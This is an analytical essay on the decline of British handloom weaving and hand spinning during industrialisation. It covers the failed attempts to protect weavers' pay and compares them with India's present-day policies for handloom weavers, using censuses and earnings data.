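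Landes thought weavers stayed more because of their attitude than because of a lack of jobs. The slow decline in their numbers, he wrote, showed the "obstinacy and tenacity of men who were unwilling to trade their independence" for better-paid factory work. There is some support for this view. Some manufacturers ran sheds full of handlooms, where the work was the same as at home but the hours were fixed. By the late 1830s these sheds paid better than cottage weaving, according to Chapman, yet many weavers hated the discipline and considered a "factory weaver" their inferior. If the sheds had vacancies, weavers who stayed at home were giving up income for their freedom, but it is unclear how many vacancies there were.

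Independence is less convincing as the main reason. It cannot explain why farm labourers, who already worked for a master, took up the loom. It also became a weaker reason to stay as the hours grew longer. Acemoglu and Johnson accept it as one reason but give more weight to the lack of alternatives, and the sequence of events supports their view.

For many families, leaving the trade was a decision about the whole household's income. An 1833 letter in Gaskell describes William Russell, a weaver in Airdrie near Glasgow, whose two sons, aged seven and a half and nearly nine, also worked at the loom. Each boy earned about sixpence a day, and Russell earned no more than either of them because he spent so much time helping them. His wife added twopence by winding yarn. The family made about 9 shillings a week, of which 7 went on rent, fuel, light and the cost of the looms. That left 2 shillings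 for food and clothes for seven people. If Russell had taken a job elsewhere, the boys could hardly have carried on without him, so his new wage would have had to replace most of theirs too.

Other families left the trade one member at a time. James Brennan, a Manchester weaver who gave evidence in 1834, cleared 7s 6d a week in what he said was the best-paid branch of weaving in the town. His wife earned another 5 shillings in a cotton factory. He told the committee that sending her there caused him "great grief", but without her wages the family would have had only his to live on. In effect, her factory wages helped him remain a weaver. A count of weavers would still include Brennan and would not show that his household already relied partly on factory work.

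Poverty itself made it harder to leave the trade. Chapman mentions weavers who could not take up another kind of work because they could not spare a few days to learn it, or the 20 shillings to refit the loom, though whole villages did switch to linen. Others owed their employers for advances on their pay. The Select Committee on Emigration found that weavers who also farmed had rented a few acres at high prices, counting on the loom to help pay for them, and were left with the rent when their income from weaving collapsed.

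Age also affected who stayed. Hickson believed that by 1840 the young men were either earning better wages or giving up the trade. He most pitied the old, who had waited for better times until their sight and strength failed and their children had married and moved away. He wrote, in a report that *The Industrial Revolution* quotes, that they would stay at the loom until they died.

Bootmaking later declined in much the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) presents a study of English bootmakers based on census records from 1851 to 1911. As machines took over, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but few working bootmakers lost their jobs. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. In handweaving, however, people kept entering for years after pay began to fall, when there was much less other work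 available.

Selective exit also affected average earnings. Chapman thought the most alert weavers left while people few others would employ came in, and that hunger and hopelessness made those who stayed less efficient. If so, average weekly earnings would have fallen even if the rate per piece had stayed the same. But this can explain only a small part of the fall, because piece rates themselves collapsed.

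Finally, *The Industrial Revolution* reports that Irish immigrants competed severely with the cotton weavers of western Scotland. Like the farm labourers before them, they would have taken the places of weavers who left. But they cannot have started the decline in Lancashire, where local people had crowded into weaving during the boom.

### Why hand spinners could not stay

Spinning at home was once a far larger occupation than weaving, and it almost vanished. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women and children. In 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that replaced hand spinning, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

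The weavers survived in such numbers partly because the machine they competed with was not very good. The ceiling on handwork may also explain why the spinners did not hang on for lower pay, as the weavers did. By the figures given earlier, the powered machines of 1795 spun cotton with less than a hundredth of the labour it took by hand. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, a hand spinner could have competed only by accepting a similar fraction of the factory spinner's hourly wage, which nobody could live on. The power loom of the 1820s multiplied a worker's output by perhaps three to seven, so a weaver could still compete by accepting a fraction of the old rate. Machine-spun yarn was also firmer and more regular than handspun, while machine-woven cloth had less of an advantage in quality, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

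The spinners could not easily follow the work, either. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, explain that women had spun all over the country, often in places where their husbands and fathers did other work. The first mills stood beside fast rivers, many in remote valleys, and later ones clustered in the northern towns. They offered jobs to women and children but few to men, so a farm labourer's family could not simply move there. Many early mill owners struggled to find workers and took orphans from the workhouse. The factories paid about twice what a hand spinner had earned, but they were too far away for a woman living in Suffolk.

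This seems to contradict the Hammonds, who thought, in a passage Acemoglu and Johnson quote, that an expanding trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners. Both accounts could be true in different places. Cheap yarn created more weaving in Lancashire, so a household there could move from the spinning wheel to the loom, and so join the trade that the next machine would ruin. Households elsewhere did not have that option. Humphries and Schneider point out that the work the spinning machines created at home went mostly to male weavers in the North.

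Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider compared descriptions of local work at different dates. Around 1770, women could find work in almost all the places the writer Arthur Young described, and they were spinning in over 40 per cent of them. When officials surveyed the same places in the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half said women had little or only irregular work. In the wider survey, 14 per cent of the 1,563 parishes that replied had no work for women. Farms also needed fewer workers by then, so the loss of spinning was not the only cause, but some parishes mentioned it without being asked. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, an Oxford working paper, dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

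Much of this loss went unnoticed because spinning had been part-time work that women fitted around the harvest and housework. A woman who lost it became more dependent on her husband's wages or on the parish, and few people thought of her as unemployed.

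## What was tried to help the weavers, and did it work?

Between 1800 and 1837 the cotton weavers repeatedly asked Parliament to set a minimum rate of pay, but it never did. They also went on strike, smashed power looms, lived partly on parish relief and emigrated. Relief kept many families alive and emigration helped some of those who left, but piece rates kept falling. London's silk weavers, by contrast, had legal rates of pay for half a century.

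### Arbitration and the first minimum wage bill

The Arbitration Act of 1800 began with a joint petition from masters and journeymen. As *The Industrial Revolution* explains, the act let weavers and employers take pay disputes to arbitrators, whose rulings were binding. The aim was to spare both sides the cost and delay of going to court.

According to Hansard, the MP George Rose told the Commons in 1804 that some masters got round the Act by naming arbitrators who lived 300 miles away and choosing a meeting place just as distant. Few weavers could have afforded the journey. The price of labour also changed too fast for rulings to last. A witness quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* recalled that before 1811 it could swing by 30 per cent within a month. Parliament amended the Act in 1804, but the new version worked no better.

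By 1808 a piece of cloth that took two weeks to weave earned the weaver 18 shillings, down from 50 in 1797. That May, Rose asked the Commons for leave to bring in a minimum wage bill. The minimum would have applied to each piece of work, and only in the places that had petitioned for it. Hansard records that Rose did not believe in the principle himself, but said he was acting for the weavers and that their employers agreed.

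Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the father of the later prime minister, doubted that many employers wanted a minimum wage. But that year a Bolton witness, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, said that the town's leading manufacturers generally wanted one and that the smaller ones had petitioned for it. The book blames small masters with little capital for most of the wage-cutting, so some of them may have been asking for a law against the cuts that competition was forcing them to make.

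Most speakers opposed Rose. Davies Giddy argued that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving, and that a minimum would encourage parents to raise still more children as weavers. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, said a minimum would create no extra work and that employers would keep only their best weavers. Peel blamed the closing of foreign markets during the war with Napoleon, which he thought had hurt employers even more than weavers. Rose withdrew the motion without a vote.

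The war cannot be the whole explanation, because weavers earned far less in 1820, five years after it ended, than in 1806. Giddy had the better argument. If a minimum wage made weaving more attractive, even more people would compete for the same work unless the law also limited entry to the trade.

A select committee considered the proposal in 1808 and unanimously called it "wholly inadmissible in principle", which became the standard answer. When Lancashire weavers petitioned again in 1809, Giddy wanted the House to dismiss the petition at once because he thought it kinder to end their hopes. Perceval thought that too harsh and let the petition lie on the table. Hansard shows that the matter ended there, and that in 1828 the minister Charles Grant was still turning petitioners away in almost the same words as the committee.

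Another committee, whose report appears in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, considered petitions from Manchester, Bolton and the west of Scotland in 1811. It rejected wage controls, limits on the number of workers and any restrictions on machinery. It was most hostile to giving the weavers public money, which it thought would raise boundless expectations and upset the balance of labour between trades. Yet it described their distress as temporary, and aid during a temporary slump keeps workers in a trade that will soon need them again. The committee's objection would have been more convincing if it had recognised that the trade was in lasting decline.

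In 1812 Lancashire weavers discovered that a 1563 statute already empowered magistrates to set wages, and they asked the magistrates to use it. Parliament responded by repealing the statute's wage clauses in 1813. *The Industrial Revolution* points out that the weavers were taking the conservative side, since they wanted magistrates to apply existing law.

Scottish weavers got further, winning recognition of a list of legal rates after long and expensive proceedings in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. But the magistrates would not enforce the rates, and the weavers went on strike.

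In 1814 Parliament also repealed the statute's apprenticeship rules, which had required seven years' training in the trades they covered. This probably had little effect on the number of cotton weavers, because people had been taking up plain weaving without that training for decades. But the two repeals removed the legal basis for a wage floor and for a limit on entry to the trade, and a wage floor would probably not have worked without a limit on entry.

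### Did legal rates help the silk weavers?

The Spitalfields Acts combined wage regulation with limits on apprentices. Parliament passed the first in 1773, after years of violent disputes in the silk-weaving district of east London. Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016) sets out its terms. Magistrates were to set journeymen's wages at a reasonable level. An employer who broke the rate faced a £50 fine, a journeyman who demanded more also faced punishment, and no weaver could have more than two apprentices.

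Rose admired this system and thought it would suit cotton even better. In 1804 he told the Commons that magistrates had to price more than a thousand kinds of silk work, whereas cotton had only about a hundred. Hansard prints "cotton" for both trades, but the larger figure clearly refers to silk.

Opponents of the Acts said the laws drove work out of London. A pamphlet of 1822, as summarised by the free-market website Mises Daily, argued that wages above the market rate caused unemployment and would send the industry to other parts of the country or abroad. The economist David Ricardo, then an MP, spoke against any delay in repealing the Acts. "The principles of true political economy never changed," he told the House, in a speech quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824.

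According to Hansard, John Bowring, an MP and free-trade campaigner, said in 1835 that weavers of bandanas (printed silk handkerchiefs) had received 4s 8d to 5s 3d in Spitalfields for work that paid 3s to 3s 6d in Manchester. He claimed that a large part of the trade had left London before the repeal, and that the rest would soon have followed.

Bowring's prices also show that the law held up the rate. A London weaver with work received at least 50% more than one in Manchester, though part of the gap may have reflected better cloth or the higher cost of living in London. James Mitchell, who later investigated the trade for the Royal Commission on handloom weavers, wrote in a passage quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* that the Acts secured a fixed price for labour but not full employment. When fashion changed, some weavers had no work, and those without savings were in distress. But the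 remaining work still paid the full price, and the weavers prospered again when demand returned. After the repeal, a slump could also lower the rate, which might stay low after demand recovered.

It is harder to say whether the weavers were better off overall. Bowring said they were better off after the repeal, and reminded the House of the ragged processions of unemployed weavers under the old system. However, two of his examples of low pay are not evidence against the Acts. One concerned ribbon weavers in 1818, whose trade was centred on Coventry, where the Acts did not apply. The other dated from 1826, two years after the repeal.

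*The Industrial Revolution* states that silk weavers were in great difficulties from 1824 onwards. But Parliament was opening the market to foreign silk at about the same time, and improved weaving in Manchester and Macclesfield was undercutting London. The end of legal rates was only one of several changes, so the weavers' later difficulties cannot settle the argument over those rates. *The Spitalfields Acts and the classics* (Hupfel, 2012) finds that economists' concerns shifted in these years from freeing trade to problems within the industry.

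The Acts probably protected the pay of weavers who had work but led to the loss of some jobs in London. A national law would have stopped employers from moving work to a cheaper English town, but it could not have stopped foreign competition, which mattered more for cotton because so much of the cloth was exported.

### Strikes, riots and price lists

Without legal rates, weavers could try to enforce their own, but the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made that a crime. The 1800 Act, reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, covered agreements among workmen "for obtaining an advance of wages". Magistrates could jail those who made such agreements.

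Weavers went on strike anyway, including in 1808 and 1818, according to the Open University. The Scottish strike over the unenforced rates began late in 1812, though *The Industrial Revolution* dates it to 1813. The authorities ended it by jailing strikers. Some of these strikes may have won a temporary rise, but none had a lasting effect. By 1820 weekly earnings were about two fifths of what they had been in 1806.

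After Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, the weavers were free to combine to raise their wages, and the MP William Clay argued in 1835 that they therefore needed no help from the law. But combining would have been very difficult, because they worked in thousands of separate cottages, most had no savings to live on during a strike, and an employer could easily find someone else to take the yarn. Bowring, who approved of unions, thought they raised wages by restricting the supply of labour. Weavers had no way to do that. According to Maxwell, the weavers' advocate in Parliament, the trades that could do it kept weavers out. He said their members pitied the weavers but feared being dragged down to the same condition.

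In April 1826, during the long depression, crowds in east Lancashire attacked 21 mills and destroyed more than 1,000 power looms. An Open University article stresses that they were disciplined, leaving other property alone and trying not to hurt anyone. It interprets the attacks as a desperate message to a government that had ignored petitions and strikes. Many townspeople helped. Thomas Duckworth, a sixteen-year-old weaver, recalled that soldiers who met his group on the road gave their sandwiches to the hungry crowd. Two days later, at Chatterton, troops shot six people dead.

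The riots did little to slow the spread of power looms. The crowds in 1826 destroyed the equivalent of only about 7 per cent of the looms that existed in 1820, and a smaller share of the 1826 total, because many more had been installed by then. Mill owners kept installing them after the riots.

The riots persuaded some manufacturers to agree on a standard rate for handweaving, though they admitted it was a starvation wage. Those who paid it were then open to being undersold by competitors who did not. They asked William Huskisson, the President of the Board of Trade, to make a minimum rate binding on everyone, but he refused.

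The same thing happened in other towns. Hansard records an MP telling the Commons in 1819 that ribbon manufacturers had agreed on proper pay, but "first one and then another" disregarded the agreement until it collapsed. Bowring reported that all the respectable manufacturers in Coventry accepted a list of prices, which lasted less than a week. He took this as proof that price lists were useless, but it is at least as good an argument for a legal minimum, since these employers had been willing to pay more and gave up because others would not.

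### The bill of 1835

John Maxwell and the cotton manufacturer John Fielden, MP for Oldham, made the most serious attempt to have weavers' pay rates fixed by law. Maxwell obtained a select committee in 1834. When he asked the House to reappoint it the next year, he brought a petition signed by 12,000 weavers in Perth, according to Hansard. The committee recommended Fielden's plan, under which local boards would fix rates in each district at regular intervals. Its supporters wanted respectable manufacturers to set a rate that the worst employers would have to pay.

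The committee was divided. It had 67 members, but according to Bowring only 25 were present when it adopted its report, and ten of those, including him, voted against it. Some members wanted to go much further and tax machinery until handwork was as cheap. Bowring thought this was a terrible idea, but more consistent than the report's. He argued that a law that raised the price of handweaving and left the power loom alone would give manufacturers another reason to buy power looms.

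This objection's strength depended on how high the boards set the rate. Suppose again that a power loom wove a piece for 1 shilling while handweavers accepted 8d. A minimum of 11d would have raised their pay by more than a third and still left handwork cheaper, but a minimum of 1s 3d would have sent the work to the power loom. A modest minimum could therefore have helped, but only until the machines improved again, and because cloth would have cost more, less would have sold and some weavers would have lost their jobs. Maxwell himself told the House that when food prices pushed wages up, manufacturers brought in machinery to avoid paying more.

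Charles Poulett Thomson, by then President of the Board of Trade, listed the five causes of distress given in the committee's report: machinery, wartime taxes, the heavier burden of tax after changes to the currency, exports of yarn, and competition among employers with low profits. He asked how a minimum wage could cure any of them. It could not have cured the first four, but it was meant to address the fifth directly.

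Bowring also doubted that anyone could enforce a legal price. If the price was 10 shillings and a starving weaver could get work only at 9, he would take the 9. Employers could also evade the legal price by changing the length, width or quality of the cloth. He had a good point, because they had already done this. *The Industrial Revolution* mentions in a footnote that before 1808 employers had made the pieces longer while paying less for each.

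Bowring's most dramatic example was the French city of Lyons, where the prefect, the government's local head, had approved a legal list of prices for silk weaving. Within a week, employers were breaking it. Some gave out no work, and many weavers accepted less than the listed prices. The magistrates could not force anyone to hire. The weavers took up arms and seized the town, and the government dismissed the prefect and abolished the list. Bowring had seen the suffering there himself, but he was the bill's best-prepared opponent and chose cases that suited him. Lyons shows the danger of promising a legal wage that nobody can enforce, but it is weaker evidence about a law with real penalties, like the one in Spitalfields.

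Supporters replied that Parliament protected nearly everyone else. The Corn Laws kept up the price of landowners' crops by restricting grain imports. The MP George Robinson called a minimum wage absurd but said he would vote for it because the House had already set a minimum price for the people's food. William Gillon pointed out that Parliament had voted £20 million to the owners of West Indian slaves when it abolished slavery, and offered to second a motion to give the weavers the same sum. That would have been £25, or about 21 months' earnings at 5s 6d a week, for each of the 800,000 people Lord Dudley Stuart counted as living by weaving.

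The House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. In 1837 he proposed a much weaker measure that would only have made weaving prices public. Bowring had suggested voluntary tables of prices in his speech against the earlier bill. Maxwell tried to bring in the new measure as an amendment to a motion to adjourn and lost by 82 votes to 39, according to Hansard. Several of those who voted against him objected mainly to the timing, although Thomson said he would oppose the bill later in any case.

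Most opponents in these debates preferred repealing the Corn Laws. They argued that repeal would make bread cheaper, and that countries which could sell grain to Britain would buy more British cloth. Parliament did not repeal the laws until 1846. By then most of the cotton handloom weavers had gone, so it was too late to tell whether repeal could have saved the trade.

### Did parish relief push wages down?

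In England the parish, the local unit of government, had to support its poor from a tax on property. Mr Henderson, whose 1833 report on Lancashire is quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, found that parishes in the weaving district generally paid an allowance to able-bodied weavers with more than two children under ten. They had no fixed scale, but usually brought a family's earnings up to 2 shillings a head, or 1 shilling 6 pence in some places.

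Critics feared that employers would pay less and leave the parish to make up the difference. For example, a parish might aim to give a family of six an income of 12 shillings, or 2 shillings a head. If a hard-working family could earn 9 shillings at current rates, the parish would pay the other 3. If the employer then cut the rate by a third, the family would earn 6 shillings and the parish would pay 6. The family's income would stay the same, so they would have less reason to refuse the lower rate, and local taxpayers would bear the cost. The Open University reports that Lord Liverpool's government used this argument in 1826 to justify giving no state relief, and calls the argument a weak excuse for neglect.

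Henderson thought the weavers' allowance did less harm than the one for farm labourers. Because weavers were paid by the piece and everyone knew the rates, the parish could work out what a diligent weaver should earn and base the allowance on that. The allowance didn't make up what a weaver lost by idling, and one who wove more than expected kept the extra earnings. Henderson worried that this drove weavers to work "beyond their powers". The extra work may also have added to the glut of cloth.

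There is little evidence that allowances caused the fall in pay. Oldham had none in 1824, according to evidence in *The Industrial Revolution*, yet earnings near the town had dropped by a third between 1814 and 1820. By 1833 weavers were the only able-bodied people there who received permanent relief. Wages were also very low in Scotland, where the poor law gave much less help and weavers depended on charity in bad years. The main fall in pay came before allowances, though they may well have made later cuts easier.

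In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration found that many local relief funds were nearly exhausted and that the poorest ratepayers now needed help themselves. Private donors had given large sums, which the committee credited with preventing outright famine. Even so, the Open University finds large numbers of early deaths in the parish records of 1826, so the help did not reach everyone or was not enough. Some of it came in return for hard labour, as in Belfast that year, where several hundred weavers with families broke stones for the roads at 10d a day.

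The New Poor Law of 1834 was meant to end allowances by offering able-bodied people help only inside a workhouse. If the critics were right, wages should then have risen. But the government began introducing the system in the northern textile districts only in about 1837, and many local officials there kept paying allowances, so Lancashire was a poor test of the theory. Weavers dreaded the law. Maxwell quoted a man with forty years in the trade who expected to end up subject to it and felt he did not deserve to.

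### Emigration

Scottish weavers formed societies to ask for help emigrating. In 1820 and 1821 the government helped nearly 3,000 people, most of them from Lanarkshire and Glasgow, to settle in Upper Canada, now Ontario. It contributed to the cost of their passage and gave them free land, partly because it wanted loyal settlers in the area. Many later found work in new woollen mills nearby.

In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration backed a larger scheme, to resettle more than 1,200 families, or 6,000 to 7,000 people, in North America. A manufacturers' relief committee offered £25,000 if others would provide the remaining £50,000. There is no sign that anyone did.

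The emigration scheme would have cost about £62 a family, nearly four years' earnings for a Bolton weaver at the time. If each family had included two weavers, the scheme would have removed about one per cent of the trade. Emigrating could change a family's life, but so few departures could hardly have raised the pay of the remaining weavers, especially while newcomers were still entering the trade.

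### The Royal Commission

In July 1837 the Commons voted for a Royal Commission to investigate the weavers' condition. Thomson had opposed it because he thought it would raise false hopes. By December no commissioner had left London, and Fielden threatened to oppose every vote of public money until something happened. He presented a petition, reported in Hansard, that gave the results of visits to 876 weaving families in Manchester. After rent, fuel, soap and candles, the families had 10½d a week per person left for food and clothing.

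The economist Nassau Senior led the Commission, and its assistant commissioners toured the weaving districts in 1837 and 1838. Its final report, in February 1841, concluded that no law could raise weavers' pay while so many people were seeking the work. It advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Hickson, one of the commissioners, wrote a separate report calling for repeal of the Corn Laws and a national system of education.

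This was sensible advice for a young person in 1841. The cotton factories had been hiring for years, and *The Industrial Revolution* concludes from the Commission's evidence that conditions in the mills had improved, that mill ventilation and sanitation compared well with those of the cottages, and that factory workers no longer deserved their bad reputation. Bowring had heard in committee that many handweavers were much better off after moving to power-loom work.

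The same advice would have helped little in the slump of the 1820s, when other trades were already full. Even in 1837, Charles Hindley, MP for the cotton town of Ashton, told the Commons that weavers applied to the factories "in vain", for themselves and their families. Meanwhile, government agents were arranging contracts there for farm labourers from elsewhere. Bowring had also noticed these labourers arriving and said that weavers, who were already half trained, should have had the jobs. Hindley opposed a minimum wage, so he was not simply repeating the campaigners' case. One of the agents, recorded in Hansard as "Mummeridge", appears to be Richard Muggeridge, who later reported on Lancashire for the Royal Commission.

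Some weavers also did better without leaving. By 1840, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, those in the handloom sheds "had little to complain of". Piece rates there had held up, at least in part of the trade, and weavers no longer lost whole days waiting for a foreman to give them work. The sheds could never have employed everyone, but they show that pay depended on how employers organised the work as well as on how many weavers there were.

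The last handweavers were still very poor at mid-century, even though others had left the trade, because power looms had kept lowering the price of the cloth. If overcrowding had been the only problem, pay should have recovered as the numbers fell. The Commission was probably right that by 1841 a minimum wage could not have saved most of the trade. It would have had a better chance in 1808, when there were hardly any power looms and many employers wanted a minimum wage.

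| Remedy | Aim | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration Act, 1800 | Settle pay disputes cheaply | Binding rulings by arbitrators | Masters evaded it; the 1804 amendment also failed |
| Minimum wage bill, 1808 | A floor under piece rates where weavers had petitioned | None; it never became law | Rose withdrew it without a vote |
| Elizabethan wage law | Rates set by magistrates | Magistrates would not act | Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 |
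| Spitalfields Acts, 1773–1824 (silk) | Legal rates and limits on apprentices | Magistrates and £50 fines | Held up rates for those with work; probably cost London some jobs |
| Strikes, 1808–1818 | Higher piece rates | Solidarity among weavers, against the law | Jail for some strikers; no lasting rise |
| Machine-breaking, 1826 | Stop power looms and get the government's attention | Force | Over 1,000 looms destroyed; machines kept spreading |
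| Price lists after the riots | A standard local rate | Employers' promises | Collapsed when competitors undercut them |
| Fielden's bill, 1835 | District rates binding on all employers | None; it never became law | Lost by 129 votes to 41 |
| Parish allowances | Raise family income to a minimum | Local officials, funded by a property tax | Kept families going; may have made later wage cuts easier |
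| Assisted emigration | Move weavers to land and work abroad | Voluntary, with public or charitable funds | Nearly 3,000 people went in 1820–21; too few to affect pay |
| Royal Commission's advice, 1841 | Persuade weavers to leave the trade | None | Useful mainly to the young, once factories were hiring |

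## What happens when a state keeps handweaving alive?

Unlike British governments, which refused to protect the handloom, Indian governments have protected it for decades, and the trade survives there. The official census of 2019–20 counted 2.67 million handloom weavers, according to *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, an analysis by the Delhi research institute NCAER. That is about eleven times as many as the British cotton trade had at its peak. But two thirds of India's handloom households had incomes below 5,000 rupees a month, then about 70 US dollars.

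### Did British cloth destroy the Indian handloom?

By 1839 India was the largest export market for British cotton cloth by volume. Karl Marx wrote in 1853 that the British had broken up the Indian handloom, and nationalist writers later made the ruin of the weavers a central charge against colonial rule. Some historians instead think the weavers adapted. *‘Deindustrialization’ Revisited* (1991), a study of the Central Provinces, summarises their argument that people bought more cloth as incomes rose, cheap machine-spun yarn made up for the lower price of cloth, and weavers took up new techniques and more valuable products.

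There is some evidence for both views. In the district of Nimar in the late 1860s, English yarn cost a quarter as much as locally spun yarn. This helped weavers, as cheap yarn had in Lancashire, and put hand spinners out of work. But an official report of 1877–78 described handweaving as close to collapse in a few places and weavers elsewhere as working so hard that they glutted the market with cheap goods.

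District officials kept reporting that weavers were in trouble, but in 1881 the colonial census commissioner argued that they were holding their own. J. B. Fuller, an official in the province, found that they disagreed because the census takers had treated caste as occupation. Population growth in a weaving caste therefore looked like growth in the trade. The census counted 102,735 Koshtis in 1872 and 129,559 in 1881, for example, whether or not they still wove.

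In *Communities of skill in the age of capitalism*, Rai (2021) studies Muslim weavers in the United Provinces of northern India in the twentieth century. He finds that they actively preserved and reinvented their skills, but within networks of merchants, moneylenders and middlemen who exploited them. Until the 1990s, he adds, the open market offered very few other jobs. Adaptation can therefore explain why so many people still wove, but it doesn't show that they lived well.

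### Cooperatives, yarn and reserved cloth

The main tool India inherited from the independence movement was the cooperative. *Handloom Weavers* (Karli Srinivasulu, 2025) explains that nationalists and the Left organised weavers into cooperatives to free them from traders who also lent them money, and from master weavers, who employ other weavers and sell their cloth. A cooperative can buy yarn in bulk and sell its members' cloth, so they don't depend on one trader for both. After independence, governments continued to support the cooperatives, largely because handweaving employed so many people in the countryside.

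Meanwhile, the number of power looms rose from 150,000 in 1963 to 309,000 in 1975, according to Srinivasulu, who also reports that a Planning Commission committee estimated that each new one displaced six handlooms. At that rate, the increase would have displaced about 950,000 handlooms. Independent weavers, who bought their own yarn and sold their own cloth, suffered most. Many of the men moved to towns to work for master weavers, and many of the women turned to rolling beedis, a kind of cheap cigarette.

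India's parliament passed *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* in March of that year to reserve certain kinds of cloth for handlooms. The Act came into force a year later (India Code). An advisory committee recommends which articles to reserve. Under CaseMine's text of the Act, it must consider, among other things, how much employment a reservation would create and the interests of people in the handloom industry. Once the government reserves an article, nobody may make it on any other kind of loom. Officials can inspect and seize cloth, and offenders face penalties, according to a summary by the People's Archive of Rural India.

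The Act originally protected 22 articles. The government cut the list to 11 in 1996, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of sub-committee for the issue of amendment of definition of “Handloom”* (2013).

The ban restricts the owners of power looms but does not require anyone to pay handweavers more. When asked in parliament about the weavers' low incomes, the minister Darshana Jardosh replied that India's main wage law, the Minimum Wages Act, did not apply to handweaving because it was mainly a household activity. When asked whether low incomes were driving people out of the trade, she pointed out in the same answer, published by the Ministry of Textiles, that the number of handloom households had gone up.

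The government also spends money on the trade. In *Handloom weaving the future of Viksit Bharat*, the textiles minister, Singh (2026), lists 797 handloom clusters, over 124,000 improved looms, training for nearly 97,000 artisans, and a scheme that supplies weavers with subsidised yarn. The figures cover a decade. Even if every improved loom went to a different weaver, fewer than one weaver in twenty received one.

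It is hard to say how much any of this helped the trade survive. Handweaving had already lasted through more than a century of British imports and two decades of rapid power-loom growth before the 1985 Act. Srinivasulu thinks that handweavers, unlike most village potters and blacksmiths, have stayed in their occupation because there are so many of them. The lack of other work probably mattered at least as much as the law.

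### Power-loom cloth under a handloom label

*The Slick Sleeky Disguise*, an article in The Secretariat, cites a member of Creative Dignity, a group that supports artisans, who said that a product costing ₹1,300 to make by hand would cost about ₹350 on a power loom. If a trader sold the power-loom version as handloom for ₹1,200, the customer would think it was a bargain, the trader would make ₹850, and an honest seller of handwoven cloth could not match the price without losing money. If protection raises the price of genuine handloom cloth, faking it becomes more profitable.

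The Secretariat found the practice at a trade fair in New Delhi in 2025, where a salesperson at a handloom stall quietly admitted to a customer that the goods were a mixture of handloom and power-loom cloth. In Kerala, shops sell power-loom cloth under the name of Chendamangalam, a town whose weavers still work by hand. Ajithkumar Gothuruth, a former secretary of a weavers' cooperative there, said that producers often breach the reservation rules and that sellers misuse the Handloom Mark, the official label for genuine handloom cloth. Many customers cannot tell handloom from power-loom cloth by looking.

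Better labels would help only with customers who want handwoven cloth. One visitor to the fair preferred power-loom goods because they were cheap and often well made. Online, imitations of tie-dyed bandhej sarees start at ₹289, and sarees with zari (metallic thread) start at ₹400, according to The Week's *Bandhej, Ikkat and Zari are everywhere, but India's artisans are struggling*. Only a ban on making imitations could protect weavers from losing customers who knowingly buy them. Such a ban would also make cloth more expensive for people who may be as poor as the weavers.

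### How many weavers are there, and what do they earn?

India has taken four handloom censuses, in 1987–88, 1995–96, 2009–10 and 2019–20, according to a ministerial answer to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024). The government was still using the 2019–20 totals in August 2026 (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The table compares the two most recent censuses. Its first three rows come from NCAER and the fourth from Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020). "Workers" includes people in allied jobs, such as winding yarn.

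| | 2009–10 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom households | 2.78 million | 3.14 million |
| Handloom workers | 4.33 million | 3.52 million |
| Days worked in the year | 183 | 208 |
| Households earning under ₹5,000 a month | 99% | 67% |

Jardosh was right that the number of households had risen, by 13 per cent, but the number of workers had fallen by 19 per cent. NCAER finds this puzzling and suggests that the remaining workers may have woven on more days. If the days in the table are an average per worker, total work fell by about 8 per cent. A minister can therefore describe the decade as growth or decline, depending on whether she counts households or workers.

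Other surveys find far fewer weavers. India's regular labour force survey suggests about 1.45 million, including people who work power looms, and two business surveys together give 1.38 million. The counts differ partly because the handloom census starts from households with looms and asks whether anyone wove in the past year, while the labour force survey classifies people mainly by what they did for most of the year and misses many seasonal migrants. NCAER does not say which is right and recommends a pilot study to compare the methods.

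Most of the apparent improvement in household earnings is inflation, because consumer prices in India roughly doubled over the decade, though real incomes probably rose for some households. The average household earned ₹3,042 a month in 2009–10. Households that earned under ₹5,000 that year are more fairly compared with those that earned under ₹10,000 in 2019–20. About 93 per cent of households were below ₹10,000 in the later census, including some 824,000 that earned between ₹5,001 and ₹10,000.

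Newer evidence supports this. A study by the Crafts Council of India and the Institute of Human Development, reported in The Week in 2026, found that the average wage of artisans in five states was ₹270, presumably per day, though the article does not give the period. At that daily rate, someone who worked 25 days a month would make ₹6,750. More than half of the handloom units in the study reported financial difficulties.

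### Who gets the money from a saree?

Lakshmannan, a weaver from Pochampally in the southern state of Telangana, had been in the trade for 40 years when he described his work to an interviewer in 2021. The Week quotes him as saying that he worked ten to twelve hours a day, wove five or six sarees a month and earned ₹9,500. He therefore earned about ₹1,600 to ₹1,900 for each saree, which took him four to seven days.

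Luxury brands now use handwoven cloth in their clothes. Two of them told The Week that an artisan's share depends on the difficulty of the technique and the time it takes. The magazine gives no percentage but reports that only a small part of the marked-up price may reach artisans because so many others handle the goods first. Most artisans in the study depended on contractors or master weavers to sell their work. Gita Ram, a former head of the Crafts Council, said only master weavers had access to markets.

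Master weavers do much the same job as the putters-out of Lancashire. Some give out yarn for people to weave at home, and others run workshops. About 48 per cent of weavers in Andhra Pradesh and 49 per cent in Telangana work for master weavers, according to Dang et al., who drew on 72 interviews and group discussions with women weavers and others in the two states. Many weavers borrow from a master weaver and keep working for him to repay the loan. Others stay because their families have worked together for generations, because he offers better-paid silk work, or because they can weave for a few hours a day around their housework.

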